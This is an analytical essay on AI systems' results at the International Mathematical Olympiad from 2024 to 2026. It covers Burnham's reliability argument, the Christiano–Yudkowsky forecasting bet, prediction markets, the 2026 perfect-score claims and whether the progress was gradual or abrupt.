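With human help, models did better. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5 confidently answered 4048 when left alone. Told to check small cases with code, it found that this was wrong but settled on the formula that fails at 9 × 9. A person then pointed out that 2025 is 45² and suggested looking at perfect squares, and the model found the pattern and the answer. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the method of marking squares and the link to the Erdős–Szekeres theorem. The hint about perfect squares pointed to the feature of 2025 that matters, although Wu and colleagues consider such prompts generic. Solutions had also been public for months by then. The experiment shows that the models could use the necessary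 ideas once someone had narrowed the search, but not that they could solve the problem unaided.

In February 2026, a Lean user announced in the Zulip Chat Archive what they believed to be the first complete formal proof, about 4,700 lines long and written with AI. In June, Zhang and colleagues reported that all ten models they tested, including GPT-5.5, failed on the problem without help. GPT-5.5 averaged 65.4% on their set of 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, and the four strongest models all did worst on problems about whether an object exists and how to construct it.

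### Burnham's case: reliability, not new reasoning

Burnham argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (7 August 2025) that the two gold-medal scores showed progress in reliability but no sign of a new reasoning ability.

Solving five problems rated 25 or below was no surprise, partly because of earlier results. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, had solved Problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5. MathArena thought that fixing "relatively minor logical issues" could soon improve such scores a lot.

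Burnham had hoped for a problem that required creativity without being extremely hard for people, but the 2025 olympiad didn't include one. In his view, Problems 1 to 5 required only abilities that existing models had already demonstrated.

Burnham accepts that the reliability was a real achievement. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and he found no logical gaps in any of the five. Solving all five problems in a single run is harder than solving each now and then. A model that solves each problem half the time will solve all five in only about 3% of its runs. To solve all five in half of its runs, it would need a success rate of about 87% on each. Burnham thinks such reliability in prose proofs matters well beyond mathematics, for any task where experts recognise good work but a computer can't check it.

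### Where the argument is weaker

Reliability and reasoning ability are more closely related than the argument suggests. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the proof in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 90%. A more reliable model can therefore complete longer proofs, and the length of the proof is part of what makes a problem hard. But greater reliability wouldn't help a model much in thinking of the marked squares in Problem 6.

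Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* (Halberstadt, 2025), found the new ability to write proofs well surprising in itself. Nesov expected that it could provide enough training data for ordinary reasoning models to understand proofs reliably within months. This view is compatible with Burnham's assessment of the five problems, but Nesov considered the achievement much more significant.

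The comparison with earlier systems also depends on ratings that measure difficulty for people. In MathArena's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on Problem 3, rated 25, than on Problems 1 and 2, rated 5 and 20. A model's success on a problem rated 30 was therefore weak evidence that it could solve everything rated lower. Problems are also rated harder if they need specialised knowledge. Step 4 of the solution to Problem 3 uses Dirichlet's theorem about primes, which Chen lists among the background for problems rated about 20. A language model has almost certainly read about the theorem many times, while a student may never have met it.

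Huang and Yang's result supports Burnham's argument here, since their loop obtained proofs of Problems 1 and 2 from the same Gemini model. But the ratings alone can't establish that language models could already solve problems like these five.

AlphaProof is an awkward precedent for a different reason, since it needed the problems translated into Lean and took up to three days. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes OpenAI's claim to have used only general-purpose techniques as the most impressive thing about its result. If that claim is right, the advance was in the method's generality, which problem ratings don't measure.

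Burnham's argument is strongest on the upper limit of the models' ability. Solving five problems puts that limit at 25 or above on Chen's scale, and failing Problem 6 suggests only that it was below 50. As he acknowledges, the models may have had new abilities that this exam couldn't reveal, and failing such an extreme problem rules out only extremely rapid progress.

There is a little evidence about problems of intermediate difficulty. Burnham gave the public version of Deep Think the 2024 problem about Turbo the snail, rated 35, six times, and it failed every time. AlphaProof had also missed that problem. But a different version of Deep Think scored gold, and its result on the harder proofs in IMO-Bench suggests that it could solve at least some problems of a kind missing from the 2025 olympiad.

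## What forecasters expected

Most forecasters didn't expect the gold-medal scores of 2025. In 2022, experts and experienced forecasters mostly put the chance of an AI gold by 2025 below 10%. Even in the last weeks before the contest, traders put it at roughly 50%. Burnham argued in August 2025 that the scores nonetheless revealed little new ability.

### A bet about 2025

The best-known forecasts came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which their predictions differed and which would be settled soon. They chose the IMO Grand Challenge, the project to build an AI that wins gold. Yudkowsky put the chance of success by the end of 2025 at no less than 16%.

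Christiano, a former IMO contestant, first thought an AI was very unlikely to win gold by 2025 and put the chance at 4%. He then went through the IMO papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very good theorem prover would do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold, and he raised his forecast to 8%.

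In February 2022, after OpenAI announced its Lean prover, Christiano restated his and Yudkowsky's positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano put the probability that an AI would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest it attempted and keep to the contest's time limits.

Before the 2025 contest Christiano explained how he would judge the result, in a long comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. His main conditions were:

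- The proofs could be formal or in ordinary prose. People could translate the problems into a formal language, but they couldn't supply answers or make a problem easier.
- The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Its developers had to choose the software, settings and hardware beforehand.
- It could write many candidate proofs in prose, but had to settle on one for marking.
- Only complete solutions counted.
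- A company could mark its own proofs, as long as its conclusion looked defensible.

The silver-medal score of 2024 did not meet these conditions because some solutions took up to three days. It was one point below the gold cutoff of 29, but without partial credit, reaching the cutoff would have required a fifth complete solution.

The July 2025 models, which wrote their proofs in prose, fitted the conditions well, and OpenAI's use of its own graders did not disqualify its result. One reader of Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result and that the market had resolved to "yes".

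Yudkowsky had also limited his forecast to whether the capability existed. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, a rule he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle". Neither gold-scoring model was public in July 2025, so he would have lost under the official rules.

### What Yudkowsky won

The two men staked credibility, measured in bits. If one forecaster gave probability *p* to what happened and the other gave *q*, the first gains log₂(*p*/*q*) bits on the second. Taking the forecasts as exactly 16% and 8%, the possible results were:

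**Gold by 2025:** log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

**No gold by 2025:** log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 of a bit, for Christiano

The stakes were unequal because Christiano was backing the outcome both men thought more likely. By their own probabilities, Yudkowsky still expected to gain about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13) and Christiano about 0.04 (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1).

One bit is a factor of two, so someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano drew that conclusion in the post, then moved it to a footnote after a reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question. He added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

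Yudkowsky gave gold a 16% chance, so he considered failure about five times as likely as success. He won because he was less sure of failure than Christiano. Christiano had invited him to name a higher figure in advance, which would have earned him more credit if an AI won gold. A forecast of 50% would have earned him 2.6 bits.

Some readers of the post came closer. One gave 30%, based mostly on intuition. Another, who had won an IMO silver medal and served on the jury of a similar contest, argued that gold was much more likely than Christiano thought because a machine could win it without solving the hardest problem. On the 2015 exam, for example, the reader thought a dedicated program might score 35 points and still have no hope on Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. The 2025 results followed that pattern, although the best-known ones came from general language models rather than dedicated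 programs.

### The forecast that survived

Christiano gave a lower probability, 4%, to an AI solving the "single hardest problem" at any of the four contests under the same conditions. To avoid arguments later, he specified in advance that this would be Problem 6, unless Problem 6 was geometry, or unless Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. In either case, it would be Problem 3.

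In 2024, Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, so Problem 3 was the hardest under the rule. Google DeepMind's systems solved Problem 6 that year but neither of the combinatorics problems. In 2025, Problem 3 was number theory and Problem 6 was combinatorics, so Problem 6 was the hardest, and no system solved it. The results in both years were therefore consistent with the 4% forecast.

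Christiano made an exception for algebra because he expected some kinds of problem to be much easier for machines than for people. AlphaProof's long case-by-case proof of the 2024 Problem 6 was roughly what he had in mind, though it would not have counted either way because AlphaProof took too long to find it.

This success is weak evidence that 4% was the right number. A forecaster who had said 20% would have scored only about a quarter of a bit worse than Christiano (log₂(0.96 ÷ 0.80)). It does support his broader view of which problems AI could solve. On Manifold he recalled expecting AI to manage Problems 1 and 4, geometry, inequalities in three variables and certain kinds of equation, but not hard combinatorics. He thought this expectation matched the 2024 result well, and that such a system would win gold in 10–20% of years.

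### The tournament of 2022

The bet was between two people who had each thought about the question for a few hours. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity and about nearer events that could test their accuracy. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

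Forecasters in the tournament predicted when an AI would win gold at the IMO. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, as it did. Domain experts gave 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure. Forecasters also made predictions about three other AI tests: MATH (competition problems with short answers), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

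| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Of the four results, the IMO result surprised both groups the most. On that question, the experts outscored the superforecasters by log₂(8.6 ÷ 2.3), or about 1.9 bits, on the same scale as the bet.

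### How the expected date moved

Forecasts that people could keep revising were more accurate. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a series of median predictions for the year an AI would first win gold.

| Date of forecast | Median year | Years too late |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 18 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 4 |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 3 |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 1 |

The largest revision to the median forecast, 14 years, came between July 2021 and July 2022. AlphaGeometry was then more than a year away, and the best public evidence on IMO problems was a prover that had solved two inequalities from past olympiads. By the time of the silver-medal score, the median forecast date was only a year away. Anyone who had followed the revisions had far less reason to be surprised by the 2025 gold-medal scores than someone who remembered only the 2021 forecasts.

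Forecasters gave later dates on questions with stricter conditions. In October 2024, the 281 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* gave a median of July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before March 2025 and a quarter after October 2028. In March 2025, the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* gave a median of November 2025. The July 2025 results resolved neither question, because both companies had used unreleased models.

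### Prices before and after the silver-medal score

Manifold's traders bet with play money, and the price of "yes" serves as an estimate of the probability that the answer will be yes. The market on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky opened in early 2022, and its price both rose and fell sharply.

| Time | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Early 2022, before and after one trader's bet | 58%, then 40% |
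| Just before the news of July 2024 | About 20% |
| After Google DeepMind's announcement | 69% |
| A later high, by spring 2025 | 82% |
| Shortly before the 2025 IMO | 45% |
| After OpenAI's announcement | 93% |

The 20% is an estimate. The probability on Manifold rose 20 points when a website published, and then retracted, an early report of the silver-medal score, and 30 points on the official announcement. Subtracting both rises from 69% leaves about 19%. The news therefore more than tripled the probability, although a silver medal couldn't settle the bet.

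The later fall from 82% to 45% is harder to explain, because no AI system had become worse at mathematics. One likely cause is language models' poor results in MathArena's first tests on the American olympiad of March 2025. Traders cited those results in the comments on a separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest and stood at 52% before the result. Christiano's conditions may also have lowered the forecast. He insisted on the 4.5-hour limit and said he had been predicting systems built before the contest, while some traders may have been counting on an attempt later in the year.

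*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says that prediction markets implied gold was unlikely in 2025. That is truer of the real-money markets than of Manifold. A trader commenting on Manifold put the real-money price at about 30% when Manifold's was 70%, and another suggested that the real-money question was actually about open-source AI.

Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* gives the terms of a market with about $1 million in trades. The market would resolve to "yes" only with confirmation from either the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, a competition for open-source AI. Late trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar, although AI systems had reached gold-medal scores that summer. A price of 30% in that market therefore did not imply a 30% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score, as OpenAI's and Google's systems did.

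### Burnham's forecasts before the contest

Greg Burnham made the most detailed predictions, writing for Epoch AI shortly before the 2025 contest. He distinguished formal provers from language models, and overall scores from signs of new ability.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof reaches gold, if Google releases its results | 70% | Google released no AlphaProof result |
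| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity | 5% | Google released no AlphaProof result |
| At least one language model solves three problems | 60% | Two models solved five |
| A language model gives a creative solution or solves Problem 3 or 6 | 5% | Two models solved Problem 3 |

Almost all of the 70% came from a scenario in which the exam had few hard combinatorics problems and AlphaProof laboriously solved the rest. Burnham thought much the same applied to other formal provers, and Harmonic's Aristotle eventually solved five problems on such an exam.

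Burnham expected language models to win a bronze or silver medal at best. Deep Think seemed able to solve some medium problems but not others, such as the 2024 problem about Turbo the snail. He had given that problem to OpenAI's o4-mini-high 100 times, and the model never solved it.

Burnham's 5% forecast technically came true, because both prose models solved Problem 3. But the problem was unusually easy for a Problem 3. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Burnham as pointing out that more than 15% of contestants had solved it, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years. He saw no creative solution and said he was "pretty happy" with how his predictions were holding up.

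That verdict is a little generous. Anyone who solves five of the six problems must solve Problem 3 or Problem 6. Burnham gave a language model only a 5% chance of solving either, which implied at most a 5% chance of solving five problems, as gold required in 2025. His forecast would have allowed a higher chance of gold if the cutoff had been lower, as in three of the previous ten years, when four complete solutions were enough. He was right that language models would show little sign of creativity, but he underestimated how well they could already write proofs and acknowledged that he hadn't expected this improvement so soon.

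People inside OpenAI had similar doubts. Alexander Wei told Sequoia Capital that in his first week at the company he had thought gold in 2025 "really unlikely". About two months before the contest, Noam Brown offered to bet on the team. A colleague said he would gladly take two-to-one odds against it, which implies he put the chance of gold below a third, but decided that doing so would be bad for morale. In 2021, Wei had predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be 30% by July 2025, and thought other forecasters were too optimistic.

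### What the misses show

An event with a probability of 8% happens about once in 12 tries, so one gold medal can't prove that Christiano's forecast was unreasonable. The tournament provides stronger evidence because its forecasters underestimated AI on all four tests. If the four results had been independent, their combined probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 according to the experts'. They weren't independent, because better language models drove all of them.

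The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A correct forecast about the olympiad is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's views on AI's long-term future.

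Part of Christiano's error was about the contest rather than AI. His forecast doubled within a week in 2021 after he read old papers and looked up medal cutoffs, though there had been no news about AI. On Manifold he called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also noted that Yudkowsky had chosen the prediction he disagreed with most, which made it more likely to be one of Christiano's worst. But he didn't think this was the main reason for the miss. Even before the gold-medal scores, he wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

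Christiano had also written down in 2022 what he would conclude if he lost. On the one hand, he said that an AI gold would change his mind about important questions:

- He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.
- He would raise his probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, from 30% to perhaps 50%. Gold would suggest that the main limits on progress were "sociological facts and engineering effort" and not the gradual growth of machine learning systems.
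- He would suspect that his forecasts in general were too confident.

On the other hand, he said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. In his view, it hardly tested trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also hardly tested whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment.

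These statements are compatible but in tension. Raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% is a large change to base on one result in a neglected field, if that result is such weak evidence about crowded ones. The change means treating gold as about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in any other. Combined with his overall forecast of 8%, that implies a chance of gold of about 13% in the first kind of world and 6% in the second. By the same arithmetic, four years without gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

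By July 2025 the field was no longer neglected. The gold-medal scores came from two of the best-funded AI companies, using general language models they were also developing for many other purposes. This makes the result more relevant to crowded fields than Christiano had expected. It also weakens his reason for considering a hard takeoff more likely, because growth in general machine learning systems contributed much to the scores.

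Christiano had also said he would update in the same direction, but by less, if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, and he had given no figures for that case.

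## Gradual or abrupt: the cases compared

The table compares the main systems and adds two from the July 2026 contest. Two Chinese companies reported perfect scores there, Huawei with a system named Celia and Xiaohongshu (also called RedNote) with a language model named dots-note-3.0.

| System | Date | Subjects | Score (gold cutoff) | Time | Problems translated by people | Proofs written in | Marked by |
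|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | January 2024 | Geometry | 25 of 30 past problems (no contest) | 90 minutes | Yes | Its own geometry language | Its own engine |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | July 2024 | All | 28 (29) | Up to three days | Yes | Lean and a geometry language | Gowers and Myers |
| OpenAI's model | July 2025 | All | 35 (35) | 4.5 hours a day | No | Prose | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI |
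| Gemini Deep Think | July 2025 | All | 35 (35) | 4.5 hours a day | No | Prose | IMO coordinators |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | All | 30 (35) | Three days | Yes | Lean and a geometry language | Proof checkers; ByteDance confirmed the score with the IMO |
| Aristotle | July 2025 | All | Equivalent to 35 (35) | Not given | Yes | Lean and a geometry language | Proof checkers |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | July 2026 | All | 30 (29) | 4.5 hours a day | No | Prose | Official IMO graders |
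| dots-note-3.0 | July 2026 | All | 42 (29) | A set limit | Not stated | Not stated | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| Celia | July 2026 | All | 42 (29) | A set limit | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated by Huawei |

### Perfect scores in 2026

Both perfect scores rest on the companies' own statements. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report, says that after the contestants had finished, companies received the problems and had to submit solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and that no language model had previously earned full marks under the official process. In the remarks AFP quotes, Huawei praises Celia's range across mathematics but doesn't mention a grader. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026) says that the organisers marked both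 entries, but quotes only Xiaohongshu on this point. The International Mathematical Olympiad's news page (2026) has a July headline about OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to gold medallists, but none about AI results.

Xiaohongshu's account is still plausible, because official graders did mark AI entries that year. Moshkov and colleagues report that they marked everything NVIDIA submitted. This was more orderly than in 2025, when company representatives had asked for marks at the closing party, as *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes. Xiaohongshu also said that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention, but it is unclear whether anyone could enforce this. A year earlier, the IMO's president had said that the organisers couldn't verify human involvement or computing power, according to The Sun's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold-level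 scores* (2025).

Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company promised to release dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family, openly "in the near future", so outsiders may eventually be able to test it. Seven of the 666 human contestants matched the model's perfect score of 42.

Unofficial tests produced more perfect scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the six problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and wrote on LinkedIn that all four scored 42. According to Jurnalul, agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the answers. Petrov and colleagues found in 2025 that a language model may favour answers from its own maker. Axiom's score is less open to this doubt if its prover wrote in Lean, as it did for the Putnam competition.

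Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) gives far more detail about a similar test. Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave eight language models the problem statements and a tool for submitting an answer, but no internet access. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each proof without being told which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled their disagreements. Cline ran every model several times and kept its best score on each problem, so a model's total can combine scores from different runs.

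| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total | Price of best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 | $1.07 |
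| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 | $0.23 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 42 points in Das's test and 35 in Cline's, so unofficial scores can differ by a whole problem even when the model and the exam are the same. The three totals of 30, one point above the gold cutoff, are the least secure. Each consists of three complete solutions and nine points of partial credit, but human graders at the IMO seldom give marks of 2, 3 or 4. NVIDIA's model judges had also credited its attempts at Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave them one point each. DeepSeek V4 Flash probably solved three olympiad problems for 12 cents, but it might well have missed gold under official marking.

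### Twenty-eight, thirty-five, forty-two

If Xiaohongshu's and Huawei's claims are right, the best AI score at the contest rose by exactly seven points, or one problem, each year. But the 28 points in 2024 came from two formal systems that had up to three days, while the 35 in 2025 came from language models writing prose within contest hours. The exams differed too, and a grader at the 2025 contest wrote in *IMO 2025* that they change so much from year to year that an exact comparison of AI models is "essentially impossible".

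Other ways of counting the same contests give different pictures.

| Way of counting | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reported score | 28 | 35 | 42 |
| Best score minus the gold cutoff | −1 | 0 | 13 |
| Contestants who scored higher | 58 of 609 | 26 of 630 | 0 of 666 |
| Best formal system | 28 | 30 by the deadline, 35 later | 42 in Das's test |
| Points known to have come within contest hours | 7 | 35 | At least 30 |

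Measured against the gold cutoff, almost all of the progress came in 2026, partly because the cutoff fell by six points. But gold was harder to get that year. Myers counts 55 golds in 2026 and 72 in 2025, when there were fewer contestants. The number of contestants ahead of the best system fell more evenly, from 58 to 26 to none.

The last row shows the sharpest jump, which came in 2025. AlphaGeometry 2's solution to the geometry problem is the only one from 2024 known to have met the contest's time limit. The score therefore rose from perhaps 7 points to 35 in a single year if the limit applies, as Christiano insisted for the bet, and from 28 to 35 if it doesn't. Neither count is wrong, because the extra days used in 2024 matter a great deal for a medal but much less for which proofs a machine can find.

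A score of 42 also ends the series, because later systems can improve but can't score higher. The same happened with AlphaGeometry's 30-problem test. According to Peking University, AlphaGeometry had needed 246 processor cores and four graphics cards to solve its problems within 90 minutes. A later program, TongGeometry, proved all 30 in 38 minutes on a machine with 32 cores and one consumer graphics card.

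### From 5% to 83% in four months

Scores for prose proofs rose much faster. In March 2025 the first language models that MathArena tested earned 5% or less on the American olympiad, and in July two models earned 83% on the IMO, with other scores in between.

| Date | Model | Exam | Score | How it worked | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best of the first six tested | USAMO | 5% | Average of four attempts | MathArena |
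| March 2025, tested later | Gemini 2.5 Pro | USAMO | 25% | Average of four attempts | MathArena |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think | USAMO | 49% | Parallel thinking, amount unknown | Not described by Google |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | IMO | 32% | Best of 32 drafts | MathArena |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's and Google's models | IMO | 83% | Hours of parallel thinking, amount unknown | Former medallists; IMO coordinators |

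The usual starting figure of 5% is too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March, the same month as the first results, and earned 25% when MathArena tested it. The best score therefore rose from 25% at the end of March to about 83% in July.

That is still very fast, but better models account for only part of it. The July models had hours to work and ran many computations in parallel, while the March models wrote an answer and stopped. Measuring what the models contributed would require a single exam and a single procedure throughout. The closest comparison is the best-of-32 test that Balunovic and colleagues ran on the 2025 IMO, where OpenAI's public models gained 21 percentage points between April and August. That gain is rapid, but it is only about a quarter of the 78 points between the first March scores and gold.

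Changing the procedure while keeping the model can have an even larger effect. Huang and Yang claimed five complete solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had earned 32% in MathArena's test. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) compares several models' results on the 2026 IMO in each provider's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, a program that runs a model over many rounds. Each round starts with an empty conversation and saved notes on what has worked and failed. Some copies of the model propose approaches, others write or review proofs, and the program checks small cases for counterexamples and the algebra for mistakes. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn.

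AutoFyn's developers ran this study themselves, although they describe the scores as audited, and Cline's 21 points for GLM 5.2 are close to the lower figure of 20.7. The British Mathematical Olympiad reports 2026 cutoffs of 16 for bronze, 23 for silver and 29 for gold, so the same model went from a bronze-medal score to a gold-medal one with no further training. If the only published results had been GLM 5.2's 20.7 one month and AutoFyn's 32.0 the next, they would have looked like a sudden leap in the model's ability.

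### From a geometry program to a general model

Generality has no numerical scale. AlphaGeometry could attempt only about a third of the contest, AlphaProof left geometry to a separate program, and both needed people to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025 a language model could read all six problems as printed. Willison found Google's 2025 result much more impressive than its earlier silver-medal score because a single model did the work within the time limit, without manual translation.

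The record holders changed in kind, from specialised systems to general language models, but general models had been attempting these problems all along. In January 2024, GPT-4 wrote prose proofs for AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems and solved none, and the general model o1 later scored zero on the same problems. OpenAI's 2022 Lean prover solved far fewer IMO problems than AlphaGeometry did two years later, but it covered more of mathematics, so specialised systems did not simply become more general over time.

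There were at least two lines of development, specialist systems and general models. The general models improved with little publicity until they overtook the specialists. The record then passed abruptly from one kind of system to the other, as it would have done even if the general models had improved smoothly.

When general models overtook specialised systems, the possible uses of the result changed. A better AlphaGeometry would have helped with geometry, but a general model that can write a careful proof may also be able to construct other long arguments, so many people paid more attention to the 2025 scores than one extra solved problem would explain.

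### Applying the discontinuity formula

AI Impacts' formula measures a jump by how many years of progress it equals at the earlier rate, so it needs at least two earlier data points. The gold-medal scores of 2025 have only one, the score of 28 in 2024, because no AI system had a score on a whole new IMO paper before then.

Using de Moura's 2020 guess that Lean would score zero at that year's contest as the missing point gives a discontinuity of zero for 2025, but makes the discontinuity for 2024 impossible to calculate. Going from 0 in 2020 to 28 in 2024 is 7 points a year, which predicts 35 for 2025, the actual score. For 2024, if AI would have scored nothing in both 2019 and 2020, yearly progress before then is zero, and the formula requires dividing by it.

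2026 is the first year with two earlier scores to extrapolate from, and extrapolating gives 42. The two Chinese companies reported 42, so the discontinuity is again zero. It could not have been larger, however capable the systems were, because 42 is the maximum score.

Prose proofs provide more data, but extrapolating from them works less well. Scores rose by about 4.3 percentage points a year between GPT-4's zero in January 2024 and the 5% of March 2025. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 24.5% in March 2025 and Deep Think's 49.4% in May, they rose at a rate of about 149 points a year. Extending the first trend to July 2025 gives a score of 6.4%, while extending the second gives 74.3%.

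**Starting from GPT-4:** (83.3 − 6.4) ÷ 4.3 ≈ 18 years

**Starting from Gemini 2.5 Pro:** (83.3 − 74.3) ÷ 149 ≈ 0.06 years, or about three weeks

By AI Impacts' standard, 18 years is a substantial discontinuity and three weeks is not a discontinuity. Both calculations have the required two earlier points, but both are unreliable. GPT-4's zero was for geometry alone, Deep Think's score came from Google, and each calculation mixes different exams and amounts of computing. A straight line through the March and May scores would also pass 100% before the end of September. AI Impacts asks for a well-established trend for this reason, and olympiad proofs didn't have one.

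So the formula gives no usable answer here. That isn't evidence that progress was smooth, because a real jump would give the same result in a field with no record of earlier scores.

### Even ability, uneven scores

Scores can rise in jumps even when the underlying ability rises evenly, because an exam has only six problems and they aren't evenly spaced in difficulty. A small model shows how. Let *b* be a problem's MOHS rating and θ a solver's ability on the same scale, and suppose that

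P(solve) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((*b* − θ)/4)).

A solver whose ability equals a problem's rating solves it half the time. The chance is 92% if the problem is rated 10 below the solver's ability and 8% if it is rated 10 above. A solved problem earns 7 points and an unsolved one earns none. The ratings for 2025 are 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, and those for 2024 are 5, 25, 45, 10, 35 and 40.

| Ability θ | Average points on the 2025 paper | Chance of solving all of Problems 1 to 5 in 2025 | Average points on the 2024 paper |
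|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | Under 0.01% | 9 |
| 20 | 23 | 7% | 15 |
| 30 | 33 | 68% | 22 |
| 40 | 35 | 97% | 31 |

Ability rises by 10 from each row to the next, but on the 2025 paper the first step adds about 14 points, the second 10 and the third fewer than 3. Four of the six problems have ratings from 15 to 25, so a solver passing through that range gains most of the exam's points at once. After that, the score barely rises until the solver can manage Problem 6. Someone who saw only the scores might report a breakthrough followed by a plateau.

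On the 2024 paper, the same improvement raises the score more evenly. A solver with an ability of 30 would score only 22 points on it, 11 fewer than on the 2025 paper. So a system that had not improved between the two contests could have gained more than the seven points that separate the best AI scores of those years.

The change is even more abrupt for gold medals, because gold in 2025 required five complete solutions. As ability goes from 20 to 30, the average score rises by less than half, while the chance of solving all of the first five problems rises about tenfold. News reports are about medals, so most people see the steeper of these two increases.

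This is an illustration, not an estimate of any system's ability. The 4 in the formula is arbitrary, and a smaller number would make success on each problem change more abruptly with ability. The model also assumes that problems get harder for machines in the same order as for people, but the results of AlphaProof and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that they often don't. The model still shows that a jump in scores, or even in medals, doesn't by itself imply a jump in ability.

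### Wei's series of solving times

In announcing OpenAI's gold-medal score, Alexander Wei placed the olympiad last in a series of tests ordered by how long strong human solvers take per problem.

| Test | Human time per problem | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.1 minutes | The answer |
| MATH | 1 minute | The answer |
| AIME | 10 minutes | The answer |
| IMO | 100 minutes | The proof |

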